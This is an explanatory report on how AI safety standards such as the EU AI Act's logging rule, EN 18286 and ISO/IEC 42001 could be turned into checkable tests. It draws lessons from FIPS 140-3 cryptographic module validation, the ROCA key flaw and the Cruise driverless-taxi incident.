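# From AI safety standards to tests that show conformance

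## What a standard requires and what would show it has been met

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out what a product, process or organisation should be like. Most standards are voluntary until a law or contract makes them compulsory. Standards for food, machinery and electrical equipment have accumulated over decades, while those for artificial intelligence are recent and, in Europe, mostly unfinished. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, depends on standards for the technical detail of its rules on "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines of April and August 2025 for the standards the European Commission had requested. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with later updates, they had published one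 by October 2026, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems.

A requirement is a statement in a standard or law of what must be true of a product, system or organisation, and drafters usually mark it with the word "shall". Conformance means meeting the requirements of a standard (EU law uses the word conformity), and conformity assessment is the process of showing that they are met. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report on assessing AI systems, adopts the international definition of a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated", whether in detail or in general terms. By that definition, "the system shall be safe" counts as a requirement, although nobody could check it as written.

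### The parts of a checkable requirement

A food safety rule described by Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022) in *Standard Setting* illustrates all six parts. Under the rule, a type of food counts as acceptably safe if a laboratory test on a representative sample finds less than a stated concentration of lead. The object is the type of food, and the property is its lead content. The test method is the laboratory's procedure, set out so that two laboratories that follow it get consistent results. The acceptance criterion is the result that counts as a pass, here a lead concentration below the stated threshold. The evidence is the laboratory's report, which records that somebody made the check and what they found. The binding is the link showing that the food tested is the food on sale, and it is easy to overlook because only the word "representative" expresses it.

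*Conformity assessment for standards writers*, a 2016 brochure from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), recommends that requirements describe results, with limiting values and tolerances where relevant. A test method should cover how to choose and prepare samples, what equipment to use, what data to record, the limits for acceptance and rejection, and how much measurement uncertainty is tolerable.

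The first and last parts need more care with software than with food. "The AI system" may mean a trained model, the product built around it or the service that a customer uses, and testing one does not test the others. Binding is harder still, because a provider can replace the model behind a service overnight and the old test report will look as valid as before.

### Who writes standards and who assesses conformance

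ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write standards for worldwide use. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC have assigned AI standards to a joint committee, JTC 21, where experts from the national standards bodies write the drafts. CEN and CENELEC do not pay these experts, who are not allowed to disclose working drafts. Once a draft is complete, the national bodies comment on it, in a step called the enquiry, and later vote. After publication, the European Commission assesses the standard and can cite it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives those who follow it a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers. Pouget and colleagues point out that a working group may settle a dispute by dropping the disputed material, so that the finished standard covers less than the Commission requested. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency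 around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published in November, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission for more openness about the drafting.

The people who write a standard do not normally decide who checks conformance with it. Under ISO's neutrality principle, they have to word the requirements so that the provider of the product (first party), a customer (second party) or an independent body (third party) could do the checking. National accreditation bodies assess whether third parties, such as laboratories and certifiers, are competent for the work they offer.

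Under EU product law, the legislator chooses from a range of procedures for assessing whether a product complies. At one end, the manufacturer alone ensures that the product meets the law. At the other, a notified body, an organisation designated by a member state for the task, assesses both the manufacturer's quality system and the product's design. CEN-CENELEC found that the AI Act uses versions of both. A notified body that doubts the provider's own tests has to carry out adequate tests itself, which is possible only if it is known what an adequate test would be.

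Running a test is also only one step of an assessment. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft guide for people who write standards, divides an assessment into selecting what to examine, examining it, reviewing whether the examination was suitable and sufficient, deciding, and issuing a statement of conformity. The guide distinguishes a finding that the samples meet the requirements from the broader statement that conformity has been adequately demonstrated. A machine can often produce the finding, but the broader statement depends on a judgement about whether the samples and the test were the right ones.

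### What different kinds of standard let an assessor check

What an assessor can examine depends heavily on the kind of standard. For a bicycle helmet, a product standard might fix the material and thickness of the shell, which an inspector can measure. A performance standard would limit the force that reaches a dummy head in a drop test, whatever the helmet is made of. A process standard would prescribe how the factory moulds the foam, and the assessor would look for signs that workers followed the steps. Under a management-system standard, the assessor would audit how the company plans, records and reviews its work, including how it handles complaints. A company could pass that audit and still sell a helmet that fails the drop test.

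International guidance has long favoured performance requirements over design requirements. ISO/IEC (1994) recommended specifying performance so that standards would not hold back technology, and advised drafters to include limiting values, tolerances and test methods. ISO's rules also prohibit product standards from making conformity depend on a quality management standard.

Practice with software has instead favored assessing the maker's quality system over testing the product. Under the EU's former medical device directives, notified bodies expected makers of software devices to have their full quality system assessed, because nobody can test software exhaustively. The current regulations no longer make that route mandatory, yet CEN-CENELEC knew of no maker of software devices that had chosen a route based on product checks. The impossibility of exhaustive testing means that tests cannot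 be enough for software, but it is no reason to do without them, since an audit of a development process also examines only a sample.

### Executable primitives

An executable primitive is a basic procedure that a machine can run and whose result bears on a requirement. The main kinds are these:

- A test vector is a fixed input with a known correct output, which a machine compares with what the product returns.
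- A metric with a threshold is a formula that turns observations into a number, together with the value that the number has to reach.
- A record check is a program that reads a log or document and reports whether the required fields are present and hold permitted values.
- A signature check uses cryptography to show that the holder of a particular key signed a file and that the file has not changed since.
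- An attestation is a signed statement, made by hardware or software, of exactly what code and data a computation used.
- A runtime rule is a condition that software evaluates while a system is operating, and on which it can block an action.

Test vectors and metrics mostly supply a test method and an acceptance criterion. Signatures and attestations are more useful for evidence and binding. In every case, people still have to decide what to measure and what result is good enough.

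### An illustration: turning Article 12 into a test

Article 12 is one of the more concrete requirements in the AI Act. It requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, monitoring it after sale, and monitoring its operation by the deployer, the organisation that uses it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I.

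Suppose a company sells a system that ranks job applications, and a tester wants to know whether the system meets Article 12. The test below is an illustration, and no regulator or standards body has endorsed it.

1. The tester installs the release version with its default settings and computes a hash of the software and model files. A hash is a short code that changes if the files change, so anyone can later compare it with the version in use.
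2. A script submits 200 transactions: 150 ordinary applications, 20 corrupted files, 20 applications in a language that the system does not support, and 10 in which a recruiter overrides the ranking.
3. A program compares the log with the script. Every transaction must have a record with six fields: time, component, type of event, model version, a reference to the input, and the output. The contents must match what the script sent and received, and the time must be within one second of the script's clock.
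4. The tester makes three copies of the log, then changes a value in the first, deletes a record from the middle of the second and swaps two records in the third. The system's verification tool must accept the original and reject all three copies.
5. The system passes if no record is missing or wrong and the tool gives the right answer all four times.

Step 4 assumes a way to detect changes. A common one is a hash chain, in which each record *r*ᵢ carries a code *h*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁), where *H* is the hash function and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous record's code. Changing one record makes its code wrong, and correcting that code makes the next one wrong. The chain has two known gaps. Someone who deletes the newest records leaves a shorter chain that is still valid, and someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every code after a change. If the check is meant to guard against the provider,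 someone outside the provider's control must periodically receive the latest code.

The number 200 is also a choice. If the transactions were a random sample of real use and none failed, the tester could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.5% of real transactions go unrecorded or are wrongly recorded, since (1 − 0.015)²⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. That bound doesn't apply here because the transactions are scripted. A pass shows that logging works in the cases the tester thought of, in one version, during one short session, whereas the law covers the system's lifetime.

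Little of this comes from Article 12. Even the default settings in step 1 are an interpretation, because a product that ships with logging switched off arguably still "allows" it. *Record-keeping*, from the aai-institute, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, for which the law lists the minimum a log must contain: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

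Two draft standards are meant to fill the gap. Part 1 of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1) went to enquiry in May 2026. It covers "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance for logging of AI systems" in any sector. It refers to a draft international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970 (*Artificial intelligence*, 2025), for much of its technical content. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard contains the technical specification and the European one connects it to the Act. Neither was final when Smith wrote in June.

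| Choice | Article 12 | Drafts from CEN and ISO/IEC | Illustrative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events to log | Those relevant to three purposes | Categories of event for each purpose; the provider selects by risk and justifies the criteria | Four kinds of transaction |
| Fields in a record | Biometric identification only | Some required information, but no fixed format | Six fields |
| Accuracy of the clock | Nothing | "As appropriate" to the event and the intended purpose | One second |
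| Retention of logs | Nothing | Depends on the harm that could occur | Not tested |
| Protection from alteration | Nothing | A clause on log protection; the organisation identifies its integrity requirements | Three altered copies |
| Version tested | Nothing | Logs should let an authority verify that the version in operation conforms to the one placed on the market | Hash of the release files |
| Number of trials and pass mark | Nothing | No clause headed as a test method | 200 trials, no failures |

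Under prEN 18229-1, the provider must examine each hazardous situation it has identified and, where the harm would be irreversible, keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. An assessor can apply that rule. It goes further than Article 26(6) of the Act, which requires deployers to keep logs for six months, as listed in BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*. The draft's definition of traceability also covers binding, since the logs must give a "sufficient account" of how the system was functioning to compare it with the version on the market.

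The most important choice is which events to record, and the drafters mostly leave it to the provider, who must give reasons. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an expert summary from the German electrotechnical association, likewise describes the international draft as imposing no fixed schema. An assessor can therefore check that the provider has given reasons and judge whether they are good. But two providers of nearly identical hiring systems could log different events and both conform, and two assessors could disagree about either provider. The ISO/IEC drafters argue that developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running. This is a strong objection to a single list of events for all AI systems, but it is weaker against a list for hiring systems alone.

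Once somebody has specified the events, the fields and the pass mark, a machine can do nearly all the remaining work in this example. Some other requirements lack a threshold, some lack a test method, and some lack any link between the tested system and the deployed one. For each requirement, the question is which of the six parts is missing and whether something executable could supply it.

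## Cryptographic modules: a standard with machine-run tests

Cryptography has a standard with all six parts in place, at least for some of its requirements. A cryptographic module is the hardware or software in a product that encrypts data, signs files and stores keys, such as the chip in an identity card or a library in an operating system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued the US standard for these modules, FIPS 140-3, in 2019. US federal agencies that protect information with cryptography must use validated modules. NIST regards data encrypted by a non-validated module as unprotected plain text, so a vendor without a validation certificate can hardly sell to the government.

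FIPS 140-3 is a short document that takes its requirements from one international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, and its test methods from another, ISO/IEC 24759. The Federal Register (2019) notice traces both to earlier versions of FIPS 140 and the test requirements NIST derived from them. Geomys, the company that maintains the cryptographic module for the Go programming language, criticizes this arrangement in *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026), calling FIPS 140-3 "basically an empty pointer" to a standard that readers have to buy.

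ISO/IEC 24759 pairs each requirement with the evidence a vendor must supply and the steps a tester must take. For example, one requirement concerns who may enter a secret key into the module. The tester enters the key in the correct role, then tries again in an incorrect role and verifies that entry is impossible. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis et al., 2026) lists several hundred test steps, though many involve reading documents rather than operating the module.

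NIST divides validation between two programmes. The Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program checks that an implementation computes its algorithms correctly. The Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, covers the module as a whole, including its physical protection, user roles and handling of keys. A module cannot be validated until its algorithms have been (NIST, *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program*, 2009).

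### How the automated protocol works

Machines do most of the work in the first programme. They use the Automated Cryptographic Validation Protocol (ACVP), a set of rules for messages between a NIST server and a client program connected to the implementation under test. Celi (2021), in *Automated Cryptographic Validation Protocol (ACVP)*, gives an outline, and Fussell (2024), in *ACVP Protocol*, specifies the messages. A validation goes like this:

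1. The client registers what the implementation can do: its algorithms and the options it supports for each, such as the permitted lengths of a message or key.
2. The server opens a test session and generates a vector set for each algorithm. A vector set is a file of numbered test cases that contains the inputs without the answers.
3. The client downloads the file, runs every input through the implementation and returns the outputs under the same numbers.
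4. The server compares the outputs with the correct ones and marks each test case as passed or failed. After a single failure, the vendor has to correct the fault and run the whole vector set again.
5. Once every set has passed, the client asks for certification and identifies the module, its version and its operating environment, meaning the operating system and processor. After approval, NIST adds the implementation to a public list.

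The vector sets expire, and nobody can reuse an old one to obtain a new certificate. Vendors can practise on a demonstration server, but according to NIST's *Accessing the ACVTS*, only accredited laboratories can use the production server, which issues validations.

That restriction matters for binding. The server receives a file of answers and a statement of which version produced them. A dishonest vendor could compute correct answers with somebody else's library. The protocol authenticates whoever sends the file, but only a person who watched or ran the test can vouch for where the answers came from. Binding therefore rests partly on trust in a laboratory, even when the tests are machine-run.

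### A known-answer test

A known-answer test runs an implementation on test vectors. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a message of almost any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Two of NIST's published examples make a small test:

| Case | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | abc | ba7816bf 8f01cfea 414140de 5dae2223 b00361a3 96177a9c b410ff61 f20015ad |
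| 2 | abcdbcdecdefdefgefghfghighijhijkijkljklmklmnlmnomnopnopq | 248d6a61 d20638b8 e5c02693 0c3e6039 a33ce459 64ff2167 f6ecedd4 19db06c1 |

The implementation passes a case only if all 64 digits match. A random guess would have one chance in 2²⁵⁶ of being right.

The second case tests whether the code handles a message that needs a second block. SHA-256 processes a message in blocks of 64 bytes and appends at least nine bytes to mark the end of the message and record its length. The three letters of case 1 fit into one block with these extra bytes. Case 2 has 56 letters, and 56 + 9 = 65, so the function needs another block. A programmer who forgot about this situation would write code that passes case 1 and fails case 2. Writing good test vectors therefore requires knowing where implementations tend to go wrong.

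Published examples are also a weak test because a program could store the two answers. The server avoids this problem by generating new inputs for each session.

### Why a comparison is enough

The SHA-256 specification gives a sequence of bit operations that determines the output for every permitted input. Anyone can write a second program from that specification to calculate the expected answers. An answer passes only if it equals the expected one, so two laboratories cannot reasonably disagree about the result, and nobody needs to negotiate a threshold. Fussell notes that ACVP refers to the algorithms' specifications for what counts as an acceptable answer, rather than defining this itself.

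Cryptographic algorithms have an exact answer for each input, and passing tests on some inputs is also good evidence that an implementation will be correct on others. The algorithms mix their inputs so thoroughly that a mistake in the central steps spoils nearly every output, so a handful of tests will expose it. Mistakes that affect only some inputs are harder to find. If an implementation is wrong on a fraction *p* of inputs, the probability that *n* random tests all miss the error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an error on 1% of inputs and 1,000 tests, that is about 1 in 23,000. The tests are practically certain to miss an error on a single input out of 2¹²⁸, so they offer no protection against a programmer who deliberately hides a trigger in the code.

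Each test also covers only its own algorithm. Complex functions are built from simpler ones, and NIST requires vendors to have the simpler ones tested separately.

### What laboratories and reviewers still do

An algorithm certificate leaves most of FIPS 140-3 unchecked. To validate the whole module, a vendor hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the module, reads the documentation and parts of the source code, and sends a report to the validation programme. Government reviewers then send back questions until they are satisfied.

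For operational testing, the laboratory must use the real module through the module's own interfaces, not an emulator or simulator. To test an algorithm that those interfaces do not expose, however, the laboratory may use a specially modified module or a simulation, according to Celi and colleagues. What it tests may then differ slightly from what customers buy.

Celi and colleagues report that testing and validation could take up to two years, and they blame limited staff, incomplete submissions and ambiguous documents. According to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*, the programme decided in February 2024 to allow provisional validations for modules that had been waiting. atsec, another firm in the validation business, reports in *The NCCoE’s Automation of the CMVP* (2024) that these certificates lasted only two years and gave less assurance because reviewers had examined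 the modules less rigorously.

The programme had 236 modules in process in September 2025. Lawlor (2025), of the testing laboratory Lightship Security, put its staff at about 15 and reported a goal of eliminating the queue by mid-2026. The queue was nearly gone by 26 November 2026, when NIST's *Modules In Process List* contained 181 modules, of which 13 were waiting for a review to begin. Nine of those had waited less than a month. The other four, all storage drives from SK hynix, had been waiting since 2025.

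Validation can still be slow when the queue is short. Dozens of modules on the November list were waiting for a laboratory or reviewer to resolve comments. SafeLogic, a vendor, submitted a module on 19 May 2026, and Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, expected validation before the end of the year. Six months after submission, the module was still at the comment stage. The shorter queue also does not show that automation has worked, since Lawlor's slides attribute the plan to narrower, expedited reviews of some simpler modules.

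NIST's automation project deals mainly with paperwork. Laboratories submit evidence in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read (OSCAL, another NIST format, does something similar for security controls). The server selects the test steps that apply to the type of module and immediately notifies the laboratory if anything is missing. Celi and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that NIST was integrating these tools into the live programme that year. NIST has since closed the comment period on their draft.

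In the draft, some steps are easy to automate because they only require a document to be complete, and a program can check whether the required entries exist. Later tests and reviews still have to establish whether the entries are true. Functional tests, in which someone operates the module, are the hardest to automate. Physical tests, such as trying to remove a tamper-evident sticker without leaving a trace, are outside the project. A human reviewer would still check that a submission makes sense, for instance that nobody has submitted a network switch as a software module.

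### What a certificate covers

The Go module, for example, was waiting for review by 20 May 2025 and stayed in that state for 200 days, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, which records changes in the public list. NIST issued *Certificate #5247* on 27 April 2026, at least eleven months after submission. The certificate lists the laboratory, the approved algorithms and an expiry date in 2031.

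The certificate applies to version 1.0.0. By then Geomys had submitted version 1.26.0, which adds a new type of digital signature and several safety improvements. Users can select the certified code, which the developers keep frozen, with a build setting. Because the certificate is strongly bound to one version, a security patch may change the module and so invalidate its validated configuration. Agencies must then choose between the patched version and the certified one.

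The certificate also includes a caveat that there is "no assurance of the minimum strength" of the keys the module generates. Even a flawless algorithm can produce weak keys if the random numbers it starts from are predictable. For version 1.26.0, Geomys added a source of randomness that has its own NIST validation. Key generation can also fail in other ways, as a case from 2017 showed.

### ROCA: certified chips with weak keys

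In October 2017, researchers disclosed a flaw in a software library that the chipmaker Infineon supplied with many of its security chips. CRoCS's *ROCA*, the discoverers' page, describes how the library generated faulty keys for RSA, a system in which everyone may know a user's public key but only the user holds the matching private key. The flaw greatly reduced the computing needed to work out the private key from the public one. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* gives the researchers' estimate for 2,048-bit keys, a common size, as about 50 years on one ordinary PC, or a month on 600 processors.

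The chips were in identity cards, laptops and security tokens. *ROCA* (anarc.at, 2017) reports that Estonia blocked the affected identity cards on 3 November 2017 and began issuing new certificates for them, and that officials had found no evidence of identity theft by then.

Affected devices had passed validation under FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3, and under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. Certified devices had contained the flaw since at least 2012. Known-answer tests work best for encrypting, decrypting, signing and verifying, and Infineon's functions for these were unaffected. The random number generator was not to blame either, as the researchers stressed. Each key, taken alone, worked as an RSA key should. bit-tech (2017) argued that certification should have caught the flaw, but these facts make that too simple a verdict on the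 tests.

FIPS 140-2 required generated keys to be hard to predict: breaking the key generation method had to take at least as much work as finding the key itself. But there was no adequate test for this requirement. A key generator should give a different result every time, so a test cannot check its output against a single right answer. Predictability depends on all the keys the generator could produce and on what a clever attacker might notice about them. Assessors could examine the method and the vendor's reasons for trusting it, but they evidently missed the problem. *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), a commentary from the security company RSA, called the flaw subtle and only recently discovered.

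Once the researchers had found the flaw, testing for it became easy. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) pointed users to programs that could recognise an affected key. A laboratory could have run the same check years earlier if anyone had known what to look for. A standard can reduce this risk by prescribing the generation method exactly. If the tester then supplies the random input, only one key is correct, so a known-answer test works again. The test shows that the vendor followed the prescribed method, but cryptographers must still judge whether that method is strong.

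### What an AI requirement would have to share

An AI requirement can work in the same way only if someone other than the provider can say what the right result is. The logging test for the hiring system meets this condition once the events and fields are settled, because the script contains a list of everything it submitted. A requirement to rank applicants well doesn't meet it, because no specification fixes the correct order of 200 applicants. Ranking therefore needs a statistical test, in which a tester collects human judgements, measures how often the system agrees with them and sets an acceptable rate, which someone has to defend.

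Results on tested inputs must also be informative about untested ones. A correct SHA-256 program performs the same few steps on every message, but a trained model has no comparable specification and may handle one application properly and fail on another that differs by a few words. New test cases are important for both, but they are more expensive for AI because people have to label new interview records or medical images, whereas NIST's server can generate inputs and calculate the answers in bulk.

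The provider would have to freeze and name a version of the model, along with the settings and surrounding software that affect its behaviour. FIPS 140-3 shows that this is feasible when buyers insist on a certificate, but also that buyers can end up with older code as a result. A provider that changes its model every few weeks could not wait eleven months for each certificate, so the test would have to be quick and easy enough to repeat with every release.

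Finally, the property the machine tests has to be close to the one people care about. Infineon's customers needed keys that nobody else could work out, and correct encryption and signatures did not give them that. An AI requirement could have the same problem if its drafters chose a property because it was easy to compute. For example, a hiring system might log every event perfectly and still reject good applicants.

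## EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001: certifying how an organisation works

EN 18286 is the European standard on quality management for AI providers, and ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard on managing AI. Both are management-system standards that apply to the organisation behind a product, whereas a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers one version of one cryptographic module. An assessor using either standard therefore learns about the company's models mainly from its documents. EN 18286 has a legal effect that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks, because the European Commission has cited EN 18286 under the AI Act.

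### How a standard gains legal effect

The AI Act relies for technical detail on harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The Commission first requested AI standards in 2023, before the Act was final, and revised the request in 2025 as decision C(2025) 3871. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects for the standards: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

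Commission officials attend JTC 21 meetings and point out problems but do not help draft the standards. Each harmonised standard that the Commission cites in the Official Journal has an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the law they are meant to cover. The presumption of conformity applies only to the legal requirements listed in that annex.

When a provider follows a cited standard, the presumption shifts the burden of proof from the provider to any authority that doubts its compliance. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider may rely on its own technical solution instead, but CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the public draft of EN 18286, requires it to justify that solution and supply objective evidence that the system meets each essential requirement. The presumption lasts only as long as the Commission keeps the standard on its list, and following a code of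 practice, such as the one for general-purpose AI models, does not create it.

A presumption adds no evidence about the product. Its worth depends on what the standard makes a provider do.

### EN 18286 from draft to citation

According to the CEN-CENELEC record, the draft of EN 18286 went to enquiry in October 2025 and the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links the standard mainly to Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system.

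The draft defines quality as compliance with the AI Act and other applicable regulations, including their protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. This definition is unusual; in ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, quality includes meeting customers' expectations. Under the draft, the provider has to work out which legal requirements apply, turn them into requirements for its system, test the system against them, control its suppliers, monitor the system after sale, report serious incidents and review whether all of this works.

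The provider must write its documentation for auditors, but the auditor may be its own employee. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) notes that, among the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, only biometric systems currently involve notified bodies, so the provider of a hiring system, for example, assesses itself.

### Three clauses and what an auditor could check

The following clauses come from the public draft. Clause numbers changed before publication, as did the annex that maps them to the law.

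Clause 9.5.1 sets deadlines for reporting a serious incident to the authorities: 2 days if it involves critical infrastructure, 10 days if someone has died, and 15 days otherwise. An auditor can open the incident file, find the date the provider linked the harm to its system, and count the days until the report. A program could check every incident this way instead of a sample.

The provider must report once it has established a causal link or considers one reasonably plausible, and it makes that judgement itself. Suppose a hiring system rejects older applicants at twice the rate of equally qualified younger ones. This could well be a serious incident, because the term includes breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. But each complaint seems to be about an ordinary rejection, and if nobody at the company compares them, the file will contain no incident and no date to check.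 The clause also allows an incomplete first report, so a provider may report on time but disclose very little.

Clause 9.1.1 deals with binding by requiring the provider to have procedures to identify each version of its system, link that version to its instructions, technical documentation and test evidence, and trace it to every business that received it. An auditor could visit an employer that uses the hiring system, note the version number and ask the provider for the matching test results. If the provider had also recorded a hash of the release files, a machine could confirm that the employer's copy was the one tested.

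The clause does not require a hash, though. The draft recommends, with "should" instead of "shall", that providers link a version to the specific models and datasets in it. A company could keep perfect records for "version 4.2" without firmly linking that label to the model its servers load.

Clause 8.4.1 requires test plans to include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting results. The tests must be reproducible and suit the intended purpose. An auditor can check that the plan contains a limit, that the recorded result falls within it, and that someone else can repeat the test.

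The provider sets its own limit. Suppose two companies measure how often their system's shortlist agrees with the choices of experienced recruiters. The first sets a limit of 70% and scores 72%. The second sets a limit of 90% and scores 88%. The first company passes its test and the second has to explain a failure, although the second system agrees with recruiters far more often.

CEN-CENELEC included a partial safeguard. The provider must verify that the system meets its specification and also validate the system, which involves showing that the specified requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. An auditor could therefore object that 70% is too low for decisions about people's jobs. But the auditor would have no number to replace it with, and the draft refers to another unfinished standard for more information on testing accuracy.

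### What the presumption covers

Annex ZA of the draft pairs its clauses with all 13 points of Article 17(1), with Article 72 on monitoring after sale, and with the opening sentence of Article 11(1) on technical documentation. It marks Article 17(2) as "not covered". That paragraph lets providers adapt their quality management to their size as long as they keep the necessary rigour. A company with five employees therefore gets no presumption that its simplified quality management is rigorous enough.

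Under another entry, the standard covers the duty to include risk management only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9. The annex does not list Article 9 itself or the articles on data, logging, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. So a provider could follow every clause of the standard and gain no presumption that its hiring system is accurate or keeps adequate logs.

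The presumption may not cover Article 17. Its legal basis, Article 40(1), names the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's third chapter, but Article 17 is in Section 3. In the recitals of its request for standards, the European Commission likewise tied the presumption to Articles 9 to 15, all in Section 2. The draft's definitions also place the "essential requirements" in Section 2, but its annex uses that heading for a list drawn mostly from Article 17.

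The EU's legislators amended Article 40 in July 2026 without resolving the problem. They left the first paragraph unchanged and added to the second a duty for the Commission to request standards that make it easier to comply with the AI Act and other product laws together. The new text mentions a presumption of conformity with "Sections 2 and 3", which is hard to understand unless a presumption can extend to Section 3. The Commission's citation of EN 18286 in October also suggests that it can. But a court that read the first paragraph literally could still decide that providers have to prove their compliance with Article 17 themselves. EN 18286 would then be useful evidence but would not shift the burden of proof.

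### Missing standards and later dates

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 to the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 to AI in products covered by Annex I. The newsletter adamleonsmith described this timetable as still on track even after the standards had fallen behind. The European Union's amending regulation later postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

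The missing standards were only part of the reason. The recitals also mention the late arrival of guidance and common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts itself), and member states' delays in setting up supervisory authorities. The recitals set calendar dates that don't depend on the standards being ready, and only call on the Commission to have supporting measures in place in time.

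The remaining gaps could be expensive for some manufacturers. Certain product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer must also have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements in Section 2. EN 18286 covers almost none of these requirements. If the other standards are still missing in August 2028, these manufacturers will have to use a procedure that involves a third party.

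### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificates

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes it as the first international standard with requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same structure as ISO's standards on quality and information security.

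| Clause | Subject | Evidence an auditor might examine |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Context of the organisation | A statement of which AI systems and departments are in scope |
| 5 | Leadership | An AI policy approved by top management |
| 6 | Planning | Risk assessments and plans for treating the risks |
| 7 | Support | Training records and rules for internal and external communication |
| 8 | Operation | Records of changes to AI systems and of impact assessments |
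| 9 | Performance evaluation | Internal audit reports and minutes of management reviews |
| 10 | Improvement | A list of faults, with their causes and corrections |

Annex A adds 38 controls, grouped under nine objectives. A control is a safeguard or check that an organisation commits to operate, such as documenting where training data came from. Organisations do not have to adopt all 38. They record in a "statement of applicability" which ones they use and why they left out the others.

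Certification is voluntary. An outside certification body usually carries out the first audit in two stages. In the first, auditors read the documentation and decide whether the organisation is ready. In the second, they interview staff and sample records to see whether people do what the documents describe. They may find that a requirement is met, note an opportunity for improvement, or report a minor or major nonconformity. The organisation must address any major nonconformities before the body will issue a certificate. According to Dhiman, certificates are typically valid for three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

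None of these steps involves running a model. An auditor may read a test report, but mainly to find out whether the company tests its systems as planned and acts on the results. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) points out that an assessment against ISO/IEC 42001 does not validate the safety or security of the systems an organisation manages. The organisation also decides which of its activities are in scope. A company can replace all its models during the three years and keep its certificate.

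The certificate does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act either. The European Commission considers the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 out of line with the quality management that the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard. Certified companies can still reuse some of their work, because EN 18286 adapts several passages from ISO/IEC 42001 and copies one, on documenting nonconformities, word for word.

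### The Cruise incident

In October 2023, a vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise in San Francisco. The taxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over, with the pedestrian still underneath.

Surve and colleagues later used their method, CEDAR-42001, to compare the public record of the incident with ISO/IEC 42001. The method breaks clauses 4 to 10 of the standard into 159 questions. For each question, an assessor codes the evidence, and a program applies 26 rules to classify the result as conforming or not. The method then adds what a conformity audit doesn't provide: which part of the system the finding concerns, how well established the practice is, how well established it should be given the risk, and what to do next.

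The public record was sufficient to answer 51 of the 159 questions, and 50 of the answers were nonconformities, so the exercise gives no reason to think that Cruise would have passed an audit. But a manager who saw only the grades could not tell which correction would keep a car from dragging someone along the road. One major nonconformity, under clause 7.4, concerned communication and disclosure, and calls for changes in how a company reports to the authorities. Another major nonconformity, under clause 8.1, concerned the software that moved the car after the collision, and calls for changes in how the company's cars drive.

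Further findings fell under perception, because the car had lost track of where the pedestrian was, and under human supervision, because remote staff could not step in before the manoeuvre ended. The method is useful for sorting findings, but this case is weak evidence that it works, because the assessment came after the investigations had established what went wrong, and public accident reports rarely describe what a company did well. The authors also acknowledge that other assessors might classify the same evidence differently.

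CEDAR-42001 does not test the vehicle either. A more direct check would simulate a collision that leaves a person under the car and require the car to stay where it is. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to plan and control its operations, but it does not prescribe that scenario or any other.

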